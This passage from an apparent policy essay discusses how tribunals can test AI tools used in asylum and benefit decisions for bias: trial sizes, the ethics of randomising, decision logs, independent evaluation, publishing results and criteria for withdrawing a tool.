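The figure for randomising members assumes that each hears 100 appeals, half with interpreters, and that the members' long-run gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points. The last row assumes that encouragement raises the share of appeals in which members use the tool by 30 percentage points, so a 5-point effect in those appeals becomes a 1.5-point effect overall. English judges already have Copilot, so a trial in England might have to randomise encouragement to use it. A trial would have been much easier to run before everyone was given the tool.

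The same arithmetic explains why the Wisconsin trial could reveal little about racial gaps. If its 1,891 cases were divided equally among four cells, each would have about 473, and the smallest change in a racial gap that the trial could reliably detect would be 2.80/√473, or about 13 points. For cash bail, the threshold is slightly lower, about 11 points, because the judge set it in only about 25% of cases. Even if the tool had completely removed a racial gap the size of New York's, 6.8 points, the trial would probably not have detected the change.

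Large tribunals could run a big enough trial. US immigration judges decide more than 12,544 asylum cases a month, and the backlog of British asylum appeals is about eight times that. A tribunal with 2,000 cases a year would need more than six years to decide that many, and the vendor would have replaced the model by then. The tribunal would have to join with others or rely more on invented appeals.

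### Is it fair to randomise?

In a trial of a tool, chance determines only what help the member receives, and the member still decides on the evidence. A losing appellant might still object to the role of chance, and American authorities have punished judges who left the decision itself to chance. *Randomizing Law* (Abramowicz, Ayres and Listokin, 2011) mentions a New York judge who lost his post for tossing a coin to choose between 20 and 30 days in jail, and a Virginia judge who tossed one to settle where a child would spend Christmas. But chance already determines which member many appellants get, and that can matter far more than what help the member receives.

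Another objection to experiments is that the law should treat like people alike. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin criticised "checkerboard" laws, such as a ban on abortion only for women born in even years. Abramowicz and colleagues reply that such a law is a compromise between contradictory principles, whereas a single principle, the need to learn what works, justifies both halves of an experiment. Judge Friendly of a US federal appeals court took a similar view in *Aguayo v. Richardson* (1973), writing that constitutional equal protection does not force a state to choose between doing nothing and acting everywhere at once.

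Jim Greiner, one of the researchers in the Wisconsin trial, argues in Harvard Law School's *Overcoming obstacles to experiments in legal practice* that if nobody knows whether judges decide better with or without a bail score, assigning defendants to either option at random does no harm. This argument would fail if a silent trial had already shown that the tool's summaries omit more evidence from people with interpreters, because a tribunal that then used the tool in a random half of their cases would knowingly put those people at a disadvantage.

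When a tribunal really doesn't know whether a tool will help, the usual alternative to a trial is to give the tool to every member, which exposes twice as many people to the same unknown risk and lets the tribunal learn much less. Consent is a stronger objection to a trial. In the Pakistan study, the judges consented and two ethics committees gave approval, but parties to a case have more to lose than judges do. Abramowicz and colleagues argue that if a government may impose a policy on everyone, it may impose it on a random group without individual consent. A tribunal could still tell appellants about the trial and offer a fresh review to anyone who lost under the option that turned out to be worse.

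### Recording members' views before and after

A trial can show that a tool changed the results without showing how. Asking tribunal members how the tool affected them is unreliable. When Home Office researchers interviewed caseworkers who had used the tool that summarises asylum interviews, none felt it had influenced their decisions. The researchers noted that this finding relied only on what the caseworkers reported, and that detecting over-reliance in everyday use would take continued monitoring.

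A tribunal would get better evidence from a log in which each member records a provisional result after reading the file and a final result after seeing the tool's recommendation. Suppose the tool recommends allowing 40 appeals that members had provisionally refused, 20 with interpreters and 20 without. If members change their minds in 12 of the appeals without interpreters but only 6 of those with interpreters, the tool's advice has helped appellants without interpreters twice as often.

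Some members would have changed their minds anyway because they had to think about the case again. In part of the trial, the tribunal should therefore ask members to reconsider without advice. Recording a provisional view may also make members reluctant to abandon it, in which case the log would understate the tool's influence in ordinary use. The tribunal can measure this effect by asking only a random half of members to keep a log.

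A summary contains no recommendation, so the log should show which original documents a member opened after reading it. If members rarely open any, the tribunal can't rely on them to notice what the summaries left out.

### Why appeals are a poor standard

Appeal statistics can mislead a tribunal about which group its tool harms more. The study in Pakistan used appeals to measure quality, and they are a convenient measure because courts already count them. Suppose, though, that a tool causes 8 wrong refusals per 100 people with interpreters and 4 per 100 people without. If a quarter of those wrongly refused in the first group appeal, three-quarters in the second group do, and every appeal succeeds, the tribunal will see 2 reversals per 100 people in the first group and 3 in the second. The tool will appear slightly worse for people without interpreters, although it wrongly refuses them half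 as often.

Many appeal courts consider only errors of law, so they may leave a wrong finding about somebody's disability in place. Their judges may use the same tool, and their decisions can take years. Successful appeals can still reveal types of error that nobody had thought to test for. To estimate how common those errors are, the tribunal would have to review a random sample of all its decisions, as Buckland proposes for decisions made by machines.

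### Who should run the tests?

Sargeant warns that vendors and the institutions that use a tool will find it hard to evaluate it without being optimistic or appearing to be. Greiner similarly wants disinterested investigators to study legal practice. The JudgeGPT researchers built the tool they evaluated, which is a reason for caution, although they registered their design and analysis in advance. In asylum appeals, the evaluator should also be independent of the Home Office, which is a party to every case.

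Courts would need to build the capacity to evaluate their tools. The Ministry of Justice has listed obstacles to evaluation, including poor access to good data, small samples and limited central oversight. Sargeant suggests quick, repeated tests for low-stakes internal tools, but says that a tool bearing directly on someone's rights or the outcome of their case needs independent evaluation before use. A tool that summarises the evidence in an asylum appeal should count as the second kind, even though official policy treats assistive tools as lower risk.

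The product may also change during the trial. For *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run such trials, and they describe evaluation systems that track versions as one emerging solution. A tribunal should require the vendor to keep one version available throughout the trial, and should record which version produced each output.

### What to publish

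The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which runs most British benefits, uses a machine learning model to flag possible fraud in requests for advance payments. In February 2024, a DWP analysis found statistically significant disparities for every protected characteristic it covered, including age, disability and nationality. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis became public only after a freedom of information request.

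After criticism from a parliamentary committee, DWP promised to publish its analyses of bias, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. It has since published an assessment for the year to March 2025, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, which weighs the disparities against factors such as the amount of fraud and the safeguards for claimants. Publishing this is an improvement, but the department is still judging its own model. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of European citizens in Britain, looked into possible nationality discrimination and closed the matter without further action in August 2026, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026).

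Statistical significance is also a poor guide to the size of a disparity. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* says that the model profiles about a million people a year. If they were split evenly between two groups, a gap of 0.2 percentage points would be significant even at rates near 50%, but in a small trial a gap of several points might not be. Tribunals should therefore publish the number of cases and successes in every cell, and the range of effects that the data cannot rule out. They should publish the plan before the trial starts, so that nobody can choose the most flattering comparison afterwards, and release the results even if the tool made no difference.

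### Collecting data about protected groups

A tribunal's files usually record age, sex and the use of an interpreter, but often omit ethnicity, religion or disability. UK data protection law allows organisations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality, if they don't use it to make decisions about the individual and the processing is unlikely to cause substantial damage or distress. People can require an organisation to stop using their data for this purpose.

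The safest method is a voluntary form that tribunal members never see. An independent evaluator could link the answers to case results and then remove the names. The courts service has already compared groups this way when it evaluated digital probate, the process for dealing with a dead person's estate. According to Sargeant, applicants from ethnic minorities waited longer than white applicants, and the service halted their applications more often.

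Some people will not answer, and those who most fear discrimination may be the least likely to. If 60% respond, a trial that needs 12,544 usable cases has to include about 20,900. The evaluator should also check whether results differ between people who answered and people who did not.

### When to withdraw a tool

Before it sees any results, a tribunal should decide what would make it withdraw the tool, because by the time results arrive it may depend on the hours the tool saves. Hospitals offer little guidance on this, since *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found limited evidence on how they retire models in practice.

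A tribunal would do better to keep its tool only if a trial rules out a widening of the gap beyond a limit set in advance, such as 4 points. If it waited for proof of harm instead, it could keep a tool that seriously increases bias, because a small trial can miss the increase. If a trial of 1,891 cases found no change in the gap, the 95% confidence interval would run from 9 points narrower to 9 points wider. With 12,544 cases, it would run from 3.5 points narrower to 3.5 points wider, which is within the 4-point limit.

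Monitoring should continue after the trial, but repeated checks raise the chance of a false alarm. If a tribunal tests the accumulating data ten times at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of at least one significant result even when the tool has no effect. The tribunal can use a stricter threshold for each check, or treat an alarm as a reason to pause and read the files.

Some problems justify suspending a tool without waiting for such statistics. The vendor may change the model without notice or refuse access to auditors, or a repeated counterfactual test may show that a new version omits more evidence for one group. The tribunal would then need to identify the cases the faulty version had affected and offer the appellants a reconsideration. It can do this only if it recorded which version it used in each case.
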